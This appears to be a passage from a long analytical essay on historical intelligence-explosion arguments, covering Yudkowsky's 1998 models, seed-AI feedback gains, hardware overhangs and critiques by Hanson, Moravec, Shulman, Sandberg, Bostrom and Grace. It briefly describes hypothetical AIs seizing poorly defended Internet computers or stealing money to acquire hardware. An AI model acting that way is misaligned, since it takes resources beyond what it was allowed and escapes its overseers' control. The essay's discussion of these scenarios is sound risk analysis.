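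Adding researchers also differs from speeding them up. Bloom and colleagues allow that if an industry doubled its research in one year, many of the newcomers would duplicate others' work. This is Hanson's example of next year's doubling, and he was surely right about it. But one person thinking twice as fast would not duplicate anyone else's work. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008, arguing that a hundred researchers with a century to work would achieve things that ten thousand could not in a single year. Evidence about the effect of adding researchers is therefore only indirect evidence about the effect of speeding them up.

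### Factories and desks

The weakest assumption is that everything speeds up together. Bloom and colleagues measured research spending, which pays for equipment and materials as well as people. Their β therefore describes an industry in which laboratories grew along with staff, and faster minds in the same laboratories would be a smaller change.

Suppose, for example, that each two-year doubling takes eighteen months of thinking and six months of building and testing, and that each doubling halves the thinking time but leaves the rest unchanged. The first doubling takes 24 months, the next 15 and the one after that 10.5, with the intervals shrinking towards six months. Chips would eventually improve about four times as fast as under the old Moore's law, which would be extraordinary, but the growth would be exponential and never reach infinity. Any step that takes a fixed amount of time has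 this effect, however short it is. Clements made a similar point in 1999 when he said that the time it takes to move atoms into position would eventually dominate.

Yudkowsky avoided the problem in 2008 by assuming that his designers had robots that improved as fast as chips. Nothing in the history of Moore's law justifies that assumption. He himself guessed that Intel spent much more on salaries and fabrication plants than on computing.

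He used that guess to answer people who said that Moore's law was already recursive, since engineers design chips on computers. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with the computers of 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He expected the doubling time to change little, from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen with the older computers or seventeen with the newer ones. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would use clusters of the old machines. Finney had made a similar argument to the commenter's in October 1996, writing that nobody could have designed the fast chips of the day without computers from a few years earlier, and that this feedback was necessary just to keep up the existing pace.

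Finney's account fits the record at least as well. He thought that researchers solve the easiest problems first, so the growing difficulty of the remaining problems partly cancels the gains from better tools. On that view, feedback had been operating for decades and had produced steady doubling, with little or no acceleration. Yudkowsky could reply that the engineers' brains had run at the same speed throughout. That is true, so the past could not settle the question.

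### Explosive or merely exponential?

Finney's second argument did not depend on chip designers. Early in the September 1998 discussion, Hanson had remarked that processors had become enormously faster over the century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that this was because the world still had too little computing power, compared with human brainpower, to make a difference. He thought computing power would exceed human brainpower in a few decades, and then become thousands, millions and billions of times greater. If people could also give computers problem-solving methods as good as their own, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

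Hanson granted nearly all of this for the sake of argument and asked how fast the resulting growth would be. If total computing power keeps growing at its present rate after it dominates the economy, "you get maybe a doubling time of every two years". He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge.

An economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 117 years. Finney called such growth "utterly revolutionary" in 1996. Hanson's reply was still correct, because a larger stock of computers does not by itself shorten its own doubling time, so Finney's argument gives very rapid exponential growth.

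Even that may be generous. In Bloom and colleagues' formula, an economy's long-run productivity growth equals the growth rate of its research effort divided by β. If research effort everywhere grew 35% a year, as fast as transistor counts, then with β = 3.4 productivity would grow about 10% a year and double roughly every seven years. It has usually grown about 1.5% a year. Computers can improve quickly for a long time while the things people do with them improve much more slowly.

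Damien Sullivan, replying to Hanson's post about Moore's law, objected to Yudkowsky's picture of chip designers as "constant, unenhanced minds". He wrote that designers had long used each chip to help design the next. He also wrote that comparing human brainpower with the world's computers was misleading, because most brainpower went on things like seeing, hearing and dealing with office politics. He expected machines to take over more of the design work, but he saw no reason why progress would be explosive rather than exponential.

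In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Moravec let W be the world's knowledge and V its computer speed, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, V = −1/t, which goes to infinity as time t rises to 0. If people and computers work together, progress looks ordinary for a long time, then curves upward and also reaches infinity.

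Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He weakened it and found, to his surprise, that the infinity was hard to get rid of. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the matter to one equation,

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at the start, which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n.

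This goes to infinity at t = n. With an exponent of 2, n is 1. With 1.1 it is 10, and with 1.01 it is 100. If the exponent is exactly 1, the curve is an exponential. Growth is explosive if each gain raises the *percentage* rate of growth, even slightly, for as long as the process lasts. In the table above the exponent is 2 − β, so the exponent for chips is 1.8 if every doubling of their speed doubles research effort.

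### Diminishing returns

Finney read Moravec's earlier equations in November 1999 and thought they had an obvious flaw. He wrote that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and because coordinating ever more computers and people would cause losses that he called "friction".

Billy Brown answered that diminishing returns would not arrive "anytime soon". He compared making computers faster to making factories more efficient, rather than to making aeroplanes faster, because engineers who met a physical obstacle had many ways around it. He also argued that automation was reducing friction by replacing clumsy dealings between people with efficient ones between programs. He saw no hard limit until signals travelling at the speed of light became too slow for the system.

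Brown had the stronger argument about chips. Bloom and colleagues found a low β for chips, as his comparison would predict, and they mention aeroplane speed as a technology that might have a high β. Brown said less about whether faster computers would speed up everything else.

Hanson joined in the next day with the formula he thought they should be arguing about. He complained that people who made up growth equations were reinventing fifty years of economics, and suggested starting from equations that had explained past growth. In a simple one,

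dY/dt = F1^a1 × F2^a2 × ...,

Y is output, each F is an input such as equipment, population or technology, and each exponent a is less than 1. Adding more of one input while the others stay fixed brings diminishing returns, as Finney said. If the exponents add up to more than 1, raising all the inputs together brings increasing returns. The question was whether computers would change enough to bring increasing returns overall.

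A made-up example has two inputs, thinking and equipment, each with an exponent of 0.6. If both grow in proportion to output, the total exponent is 1.2, and growth is explosive by Moravec's equation. If only thinking grows, the exponent is 0.6, and growth is slower than exponential. Finney and Brown could therefore both be right, depending on how many of the inputs computers can supply. Hanson made a similar complaint in 2008, commenting that Yudkowsky's model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest growth models include.

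### What Yudkowsky kept

Yudkowsky had stopped treating the series as a forecast long before then. On the day Hanson criticised it in 1998, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He said that nothing justified an endless run of eighteen-month doublings, and that AIs would not have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. The series also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, which is why he had called it pessimistic.

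He kept what he called a "least-case argument", which was that people who expect superhuman minds to arrive at a comfortable pace are extrapolating from progress made by human brains. Once machines can affect the speed of research, that record is no longer a guide, and the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already happened. This argument still holds, but it doesn't establish how strong the feedback is. Whether the result is a doubling every six months or an infinity in four years depends entirely on that strength.

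In 2001 a reader named Charles Hixson calculated from the essay that the curve should go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky told him that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it could start only once human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips. He expected superintelligence a couple of weeks after that. He no longer relied on the machines designing faster chips, and instead expected them to rewrite their own software and take over more of the computers already built.

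## Could a fixed amount of hardware have been enough?

A program that rewrites its own software might not need better chips. It could make itself more efficient, use the extra intelligence to find further improvements, and pass human level on the computers it started with. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) tried to work out when this would succeed and when the program would get stuck. He was answering Max More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would go straight on to superintelligence. Yudkowsky posted long extracts to the extropians list on 7 September 1998 under the title *Human AI to superhuman*.

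The program was a seed AI, which Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) describes as starting out "dumber than human" and improving from there.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described the AI's progress with three quantities. Power is the raw computing power available to it. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power, so better software means higher efficiency. Intelligence depends on both, and it includes the ability to write programs. As formulas,

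I = f(P, E) and E = g(I).

The second formula completes a feedback loop, because a more intelligent AI writes more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent again. Power is not part of this loop at first. It is limited, even if the AI can use the whole Internet, and it grows only with Moore's law until the AI is intelligent enough to design better circuits or new ways of manufacturing.

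Yudkowsky put no numbers on the loop, but one number is enough to describe it. Call it the gain, k, and let it be the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one before. If programmers begin by making the AI 10% more intelligent, the improvements add up to

10% × (1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + ...),

which equals 10% / (1 − k) when k is less than 1. All the percentages refer to the intelligence that the AI started with.

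| Gain | First four rounds (%) | Total after ten rounds | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, 7.3 | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100% | no limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3 | 260% | no limit |

With a gain of 0.5, the original 10% becomes 20% and the AI then stops improving, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. With a gain of 1 or more the improvements continue, and he called the level at which an AI reaches such a gain the Transcend Point. A small difference in gain can have a large effect, since an AI with a gain of 0.9 doubles its intelligence and stops, while one with a gain of 1.2 has more than tripled it after ten rounds and is still accelerating.

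On 8 September Yudkowsky told Hanson that he expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because an improvement is either big enough to sustain the next one or it isn't. He thought only a gain of almost exactly 1 would produce a steady climb.

This reasoning doesn't account for how long each round takes. With a gain of 1.2, the 260% improvement takes ten rounds, which is ten weeks if a round takes a week and a decade if it takes a year. Yudkowsky allowed that people might watch the snap in slow motion, and his model doesn't rule that out.

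The gain also needn't stay the same. In December 1998 Billy Brown pointed out that when an AI makes itself 1% more intelligent, nobody learns how hard the next 1% will be. It might be 10% harder or no harder at all. Suppose the gain starts at 1.2 and falls by a tenth after every round. The improvements are then 10%, 12%, 13%, 12.6%, 11% and keep shrinking from there, so the AI stops for good after improving by about 82%, even though it has passed the Transcend Point.

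Hanson expected something like this. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long series of big, easy improvements when economies and sciences had grown by accumulating small ones across a whole society. Yudkowsky answered that those processes were too different to compare. He said evolution had improved people, not itself, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. When Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions rested on if not comparisons, Yudkowsky replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He had a design on paper but no running program, so this was weak support for his conclusions.

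### Where the AI would stall

Yudkowsky expected the main stall to come below human level, when the AI had tidied up its code but did not yet understand its own architecture, or how its parts work together. Similarly, a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, may run faster after compiling itself. But it will still produce the same output, so compiling itself again will bring no further improvement.

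Yudkowsky's precedent was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design. He thought Eurisko had stalled because it could not program itself to handle new subjects. An AI that understood architecture could invent new abilities. He guessed that understanding architecture would be the last bottleneck before superintelligence, though he attached "no great force" to the guess. Even an AI that got that far might stall because it lacked the computing power for human intelligence.

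### How much power would a seed AI need?

Yudkowsky complained that sceptics usually granted that Moore's law would supply all the computing power anyone wanted, then asked whether anyone knew what to do with it. He asked instead how much power it would take to create a seed AI. He didn't know, so he considered both an AI that needed far more computing power than a brain and one that needed far less.

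Programmers don't understand how genes wire a brain, so their clumsy imitation might need a hundred times the brain's computing power just to be "crude and almost unconscious". It might take up a tenth of the Internet of 2018 and still run extremely slowly. But if it got through the architecture bottleneck and made its code as efficient as the brain's, the same mind would fit into 1% of its hardware, leaving the other 99% for growth.

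Programmers might instead do better than the genes. A seed AI could then need only a tenth of the brain's computing power to match a person, and might run on the Internet of 1998 or a single supercomputer of 2018. It would have no hardware to spare, and it might not be able to make its code more efficient than its creators had. Yudkowsky thought such an AI could stay at human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, before it broke through. He called ten years the upper limit.

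So a badly written AI would improve more explosively than a well-written one. The arithmetic is right, but someone must first have hardware equivalent to a hundred human brains. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, that is 10^16 operations per second, or about 6,700 times the speed of the fastest computer in December 1997. At the doubling times Bostrom used, a supercomputer would have reached this speed between 2010 and the end of 2016.

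A tenth of a brain is 10^13 operations per second on the same estimate. Bostrom mentioned a project that hoped to collect this much from the home computers of 100,000 volunteers. Moravec put the most powerful experimental supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS, a few per cent of a brain. The hardware for the less demanding seed AI therefore more or less existed, provided the program could run on scattered machines with slow connections between them. On Bostrom's higher estimate of the brain's computing power, the project would have needed a hundred million volunteers.

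The amount of hardware isn't really fixed in the case with less hardware. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his ten-year limit, but computers that double in power every eighteen months to two years become 32 to 100 times as powerful in ten years. If the AI needs that increase to break through, the original hardware was not enough. He mentioned that a stuck AI could manage without the increase by searching ten times as widely and thinking ten times as slowly, but he doubted that this would help if the fault lay deep in the architecture.

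He also admitted that hardware still mattered. The Transcend Point, he wrote, "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power", and raw power might influence the AI's progress as much as "all the complexities of architecture". He thought a superintelligence might be able to write a seed AI for a Mac Plus, a home computer of the 1980s, but he did not think any human could. He also wrote that someone might be able to create a bottleneck almost anywhere by choosing the right level of power.

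### A limit at human level

In the model, More's doubt is a guess about where the gain falls below 1. Yudkowsky noticed that all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or could be a sign of a bottleneck that every mind runs into. He conceded that the human level was not a bad guess for where AIs would suddenly stop improving.

His main answer was that people have never used their intelligence to redesign their own brains. Genes control how a brain wires itself, and a person's intelligence can't change that. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, so the need for food limits its size, and evolution may have stopped adding neurons while more of them would still have helped.

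He also argued that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level. If Kasparov were joined to Deep Blue, he could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square and know the answer a fraction of a second later, after a search of a million moves. A programmer with a brain region for code, like the one people have for sight, would see bugs the way people see shapes.

These arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence is a natural ceiling, but several of them depend on adding hardware. Yudkowsky believed that devoting more neurons to an ability improves it, and he cited the chess machine Deep Thought to show that more computation alone can produce qualitative improvements. These examples suggest that more computing power would raise intelligence, but they don't show how far an AI could get without added hardware.

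More also objected that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower minds, and that a community of people could match the speed of a single AI by dividing up the research. The model addresses neither point. The delays would lengthen the rounds even if the gain stayed above 1. With six months of testing in each round, ten rounds take five years, which is fast by historical standards but leaves people time to notice what is happening.

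### How much software is in a brain?

If the hardware was nearly sufficient, the size of the software job became the important unknown. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Human-level software crossover date*, repeated his view that software would be the limiting factor and tried to estimate how much of it the brain contains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data. He guessed that 2% of this is useful and that 30% of the useful part specifies the brain, which gives

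750 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 4.5 megabytes,

or about 5.

He then counted the parts that those megabytes describe. The cerebral cortex has about 104 areas, each containing about six "maps", sheets of neurons that preserve the layout of their input, for a total of roughly 600 maps. He guessed that each map has 40 modules, which gives about 25,000 modules, each specified by about 200 bytes of the genome. If AI software resembled the brain's, programmers who knew *exactly* what they were doing would have to complete 600 major subprojects and 25,000 function points, a unit for measuring the size of programs.

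The same breakdown gives a figure for hardware. Yudkowsky supposed that a mind runs 200 million small routines every hundredth of a second, at 20 instructions each:

(2 × 10^8) × 20 × 100 = 4 × 10^11 instructions per second.

This is 250 times lower than Moravec's estimate, and the fastest computer of 1997 was already almost four times as fast. His list of parts actually multiplies out to a billion routines instead of 200 million, but even that many would need only 2 × 10^12 instructions per second, which supercomputers had reached by 2001.

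After doing the calculation, he told the list not to rely on it. He wrote that the software needed for AI was not analogous to the brain's, "not even vaguely." He expected an AI to need 15 to 40 large systems instead of 100, and he thought the brain offered little guidance about anything smaller.

The 5 megabytes are also misleading because they specify a brain that then spends decades learning, and Moravec had estimated that the knowledge behind ordinary thought takes up terabytes. A short program can also be extremely hard to find. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) thought it quite plausible that the code for training a human-level system would fit into ten million lines, but that computing power could still be the main obstacle to developing it.

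### Leitl and Vinge on the bottleneck

In September 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that speeding up quantum computing took a big, expensive laboratory, but that anyone with an ordinary desktop, a compiler and a first-rate mind could speed up AI. Leitl thought an ordinary desktop was not enough.

In October 2000 Leitl named two bottlenecks, fast enough hardware and a way to program it. He added that they were not really separate, because the shape of the hardware and the style of programming have to suit each other. His search on existing machines was only a first stage. The resulting system would then look for the best combination of hardware and software, so fixing the hardware at the start would limit it to searching for software.

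For the first stage, he had in mind a machine made of a thousand signal-processing chips wired together in a cube. It would fit into a large computer case and draw 2 to 5 kilowatts. Together the chips would have about a gigabyte of on-chip memory, enough for a billion simple cells that could each change state perhaps a hundred times a second. He estimated that Hugo de Garis, a researcher who was trying to breed circuits to control a small robot, could have bought ten or a hundred times as many chips for what his custom-built hardware cost.

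In January 2002 another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, argued that software was improving so slowly that it would be the main bottleneck. Leitl replied "don't assume hardware is a given" and gave an example from automated manufacturing. A machine that guides its own tools has to look, decide and move within about 20 milliseconds. A processor that performs 2 billion operations per second can perform 40 million in that time, which is only 20 for each of the 2 million pixels coming from the machine's cameras. Evolving the control program instead of writing it would require even more computing power, because ordinary processors cannot run randomly altered code without a protective layer of software, which can use up 99% of their speed.

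His example is about robots. A program that only studies its own code has no 20-millisecond deadline, so the example is better evidence against early automated factories than against an early seed AI. The computing power needed to breed software is a much more general constraint, though. Yudkowsky had also conceded part of the case in 1998, when he told Hanson that fields such as voice recognition improved slowly because researchers had the right principles but too little computing power. But Leitl also thought that programmers used hardware poorly. In a message that Sandberg quoted in 2001, Leitl argued that they were falling further behind it, so AI might arrive explosively.

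In the ranking that Hanson forwarded, Vinge's second most likely outcome was that people "fail to manage complexity". In that case, programmers never write a seed AI good enough to start the loop, even with a hundred brains' worth of hardware. If software also followed his invented logarithmic law, an AI that freed 99% of its hardware would gain only as much as it had from the previous hundredfold increase. Vinge's top-ranked outcome, a very hard takeoff, involved "fine-grained distribution", meaning huge numbers of small processors working together, so he did not expect it to happen on a desktop computer either.

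### Five years, or ten

On 18 September 1998, Yudkowsky posted a forecast of five years with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project, or probably ten with a substantial fraction of the existing Internet. He explained that the second estimate meant humanity had enough resources for a singularity even with "no technical improvement whatsoever in any field outside my own", and that it had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

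He allowed between an hour and a year for the singularity. A program confined to the computers of 1998 could hardly transform the world that quickly, so this part of the forecast relied on nanotechnology, the proposed technology of building machines atom by atom. An AI that had it could manufacture new computers and almost anything else very quickly.

Yudkowsky claimed only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and took its feasibility on trust from Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing it. He wrote that if Drexler worried about programming such fast computers, he would assure Drexler in return that this seemed the more probable half of the forecast. He admitted that he knew of nobody who understood all the fields well enough to project the whole course of events. The fixed hardware was also meant to last only until the AI could build more.

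He made several more forecasts over the next three years, under different conditions:

| Made in | Condition | Date for superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 1998 | a brain's worth of power and a Manhattan Project | within five years |
| September 1998 | a large part of the existing Internet | within ten years |
| September 1999 | progress at the current rate | 2020 |
| 1999 | a target, set to stay ahead of nanotechnology | 2010, preferably 2005 |
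| 2001 | a small private team | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 |

By 2020, nobody had built a seed AI or the nanotechnology that Yudkowsky had expected by 2010. A ten-year project that began in 1998 would have ended in 2008. The five-year project, starting in 2005 based on Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, would have ended in 2010.

Nobody directly tested the five-year claim, because Yudkowsky never had resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That project took about 0.5% of American GDP at its height, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today, according to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten on a wiki page headed *Manhattan Project*. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan called for one or two full-time developers at first and a couple of dozen people later.

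But Yudkowsky dropped the condition himself. In 1999 he thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and he wanted to found a worldwide open-source AI industry to share the work. In a note added after his Singularity Institute was created in July 2000, he wrote that a private team might manage with fewer resources because seed AI was better understood. The 2001 forecast was for that team. Its dates were labeled a guess and depended heavily on funding, but the project existed and did not produce the AI.

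Garfinkel counts this forecast among the clearest failures in Yudkowsky's record, along with the prediction about nanotechnology. He also warns that he picked failures on purpose and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty at the time. He is more cautious about hardware. As late as 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a small team succeeding with a few deep insights and little computing power. Progress since then had used enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Garfinkel thought was evidence against this view but not proof that it was wrong.

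The missed dates are strong evidence that Yudkowsky overestimated how much he knew about building minds. They are weaker evidence that the hardware was inadequate, since a team without the right program would have failed on any computer. Nobody has shown that the Internet of 1998 could not have run a seed AI.

### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky eventually disowned all of this work. On his personal website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back, in late 2002, at his AI proposals of 1997 and doubting that they were even coherent. He realised that he had to say, "I don't know how to do this yet." His chief regret was that he had wanted to build an AI without knowing how to keep it from killing everyone.

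*My Best and Worst Mistake* (2008), another of his essays, bears more directly on the 1998 model. As a young man he had refused to define intelligence, because he had seen AI researchers choose a bad definition and then build something that merely satisfied it. He came to think that this refusal had allowed sloppy reasoning, and that nobody should draw firm conclusions from informal arguments of that kind. The model has the same weakness, since nobody can measure the gain without a unit for intelligence, and the model's outcome depends on whether the gain is 0.9 or 1.2.

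Yudkowsky also stopped giving dates. In a later interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he again imagined a Manhattan Project for AI, this time on an island where researchers could work without publishing, and said they would be working to "an unknown deadline".

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) revisited the early forecasts through an imaginary dialogue. He wrote that predicting AI from the brain's computing power had not worked for Moravec and "also didn't work when a certain teenager tried it", meaning himself. He objected to anyone using his youthful failure to prove that nobody else could do better. He also acknowledged that in the 2008 debate he had lost sight of how well AI designs might generalise and scale without special adjustments for every field. He realised this when he saw systems such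 as the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3.

He still argued that a mind could run on less computing power than a brain uses. Most neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in a moment takes no more than about a hundred steps in sequence. The brain compensates by running enormous numbers of neurons in parallel, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast sequential one, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. He added that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation, though this is better evidence about neurons than about how many operations thinking takes.

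The argument about sequential steps is a good reason to think that some clever enough program could have worked on the computers of 1998, but it doesn't help anyone find that program. In 2021, Yudkowsky held that the hardware needed for human-level AI falls as people learn more about how to build it, and that AI arrives when the available hardware meets this falling requirement. Nobody can plot how fast that knowledge grows or how much hardware each level of it requires, so nobody can calculate when AI will arrive. In 1998 he had named a date for a machine with as much computing power as the brain, but by 2021 he thought forecasters should discard the figure for the brain's computing power and start again.

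## Does it matter if hardware arrives long before software?

If programmers need decades to learn how to build a mind, computers will keep improving in the meantime. In 2010 Carl Shulman, of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg argued that this delay would largely determine how sudden the takeoff was. Their argument implies that the people most pessimistic about software should expect the fastest takeoff, though a late one.

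*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument its authors found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a brain will be cheap within several decades, and somebody will probably write human-level software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their conference talk, calls this the "hardware argument" and gives looser dates, with cheap hardware by about 2040 and an intelligence explosion by 2070.

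Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software, and the evidence Shulman and Sandberg collected partly supports them. Faster computers had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, let researchers use larger datasets, and drawn more people into computer science. But software improvements often brought bigger jumps. Since 1970 hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved on anything like that scale. Moravec's explanation, that AI researchers were stuck at 1 MIPS until 1990, covers only the first half of that period.

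Sandberg suspected that AI research has serial bottlenecks, steps that people can only take one after another. He thought the necessary insights were rare, and that a researcher often can't plan the next experiment before seeing the result of the last. Like Yudkowsky in 2008, he thought extra researchers were a poor substitute for extra years. If so, progress will be slow and hard to predict, however good the computers are.

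### Early and slow, or late and sudden

If hardware is the limit, somebody will build human-level AI as soon as any project can afford a big enough computer, and the AI will take up nearly all of it. Sandberg imagined this computer as a successor to Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was then building. A second copy of the AI would not fit, so the intelligence explosion would at first go only as fast as people could add hardware.

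If software is the limit, computers will have become powerful enough years earlier, and the project will own far more computing power than one AI needs. This is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where developers can divert large amounts of existing hardware to powerful AI as soon as they have the software. If the first system runs on one thousandth of the suitable hardware, its makers can run a thousand copies the same day.

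A delay in software builds up the overhang at the pace of Moore's law. With a two-year doubling time and a fixed budget, the numbers are:

| Years that software lags behind hardware | Copies on the first day | Further wait for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 years |
| 5 | 5 | 15 years |
| 10 | 32 | 10 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | none |

Sandberg went too far in concluding that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. AI could also be late because a mind needs much more computing power than most people estimate, or because Moore's law slows down. In either case, hardware would still be the limit, and even a late AI would have no spare machines to spread onto.

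He thought a sudden takeoff would be dangerous, because societies would be unprepared and the leading developer would be tempted to compromise on safety. He considered slowing Moore's law on purpose as a remedy, but asked who would want to do that. He also considered speeding up brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, which he expected hardware to limit. But emulation could have a hardware overhang too, if neuroscientists fell behind.

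### What a thousand copies can do

Each new human expert takes decades to train, but copying an AI takes minutes, and each copy starts with everything the original knows. A thousand copies can read a thousand papers at once or test a thousand variations of a program. They also share the original's blind spots, so if one copy can't solve a problem because it lacks an idea, the others may well fail too.

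More copies don't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If such work makes up a tenth of a project, a thousand copies will finish the project only about ten times as fast as one. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, listed speed separately from copying, since software will think faster if developers move it onto faster hardware. But that requires faster processors, or a program that can divide a single train of thought among many processors. Ordinary spare machines mostly allow more copies rather than faster ones.

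Many small minds also don't add up to a large one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, pointed out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but nobody would try to replace a person with four chimpanzees. A thousand scientists who talk to each other can't connect ideas the way a single scientist who had read everything could. He expected much more from giving a single mind more hardware, provided its design could use the extra hardware.

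### The dispute over spare hardware in 2008

*Hard Takeoff*, part of Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, describes an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already thought of. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the Internet or renting a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. Even so, fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on all the new hardware. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, which can start a runaway chain reaction just because somebody adds more uranium.

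He didn't think this would work for a stupid program. He wrote that he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's huge hand-entered collection of common-sense knowledge, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

A commenter called Phil asked how Yudkowsky could decline to make quantitative predictions and still rule out a takeoff lasting longer than six months. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could improve at a vast range of speeds, and only a narrow band would look gradual to people. Phil replied that people would be doing the early work, at human speed, perhaps for many years. He had a point, because the AI's initial rate of improvement would then depend on its programmers' pace and could not be treated as a random draw from that range.

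In a guest post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Shulman answered Hanson's forecast of an economy run by brain emulations. He argued that once an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer's wages, an emulation project is short of computers rather than experts. A government could then, in his view, give the project much of the country's server capacity, enough to run millions of copies.

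He put this in a formula. Let s be the researcher-years spent on the software so far, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The software gets more efficient as research accumulates, so e depends on s, and

ds/dt = h × e(s).

In Shulman's formula, multiplying h by ten makes everything happen ten times as fast, but the improvements come in the same order and are the same size. This is slightly weaker than his claim that ten times as much hardware would turn steady progress into an immediate explosion. If e is proportional to s and research doubles every year, a tenfold increase in hardware cuts the doubling time to about five weeks, and a thousandfold increase cuts it to nine hours. If e is going to level off, more hardware only brings it to the same plateau sooner. So in this model, an overhang can make a takeoff much faster,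 but it can't cause one if progress would otherwise level off.

Hanson thought Shulman had made a basic economic mistake by treating emulated engineers as cheap for the firm that owns them. A firm that uses them for its own research gives up the rent customers would have paid, and rivals with money could pay for research too. Yudkowsky answered that the leading firm would pay wholesale prices for researchers while its rivals paid retail, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson's objection bears on whether one firm could pull far ahead. It matters less for the speed of overall progress, since the copies do the same research whoever pays for them.

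In Hanson's own scenario, no great overhang builds up beforehand. Dozens of groups start trying once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, the first working emulation is very expensive, and the nearest rival is probably no more than a year behind. But he also expected that engineers would at first find it easy to cut the computing power needed by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold cut would let the same computers run a hundred emulations, much as in Yudkowsky's 1998 case of the badly written AI, so a project that began without an overhang could soon create one.

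### Bostrom's overhangs and Grace's reply

Bostrom made overhangs part of a general case for fast takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his formula, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly it resists improvement. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because developers can improve the system just by giving it more machines. Bostrom also described a content overhang, in which an AI that had learned to read as well as a person could quickly learn most of what people have written down by reading the Internet.

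Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group discussion of the book, found this part of his case weak. She asked why an AI that could read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the Internet. It would be just as surprising if the project had used little hardware, since hardware was cheap and could partly replace good software. She thought developers would probably have used up both overhangs by then. Each overhang could also boost progress only once. A thousandfold overhang provides ten doublings at once, after which growth again depends on new hardware or better software.

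Another member of the group suggested that weaker AIs might be unable to use the extra resources until some missing idea made them useful. In that case the missing idea explains the jump, and someone has to argue that such an idea exists. The same member suggested that a human-level AI could earn money or steal to get computers its makers could not afford, but conceded that this would matter mainly for a tiny project, since a government would already have bought them.

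Grace was right about content. Developers trained language models on much of the Internet years before any model could do most human jobs. She was also largely right about hardware, because AI companies bought the biggest computers they could long before they had human-level AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad later criticised a different part of the case, its assumption about optimization power. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Bostrom had treated the design effort behind Moore's law as roughly constant, overlooking the growth in effort that Bloom and colleagues measured.

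### Is there an overhang now?

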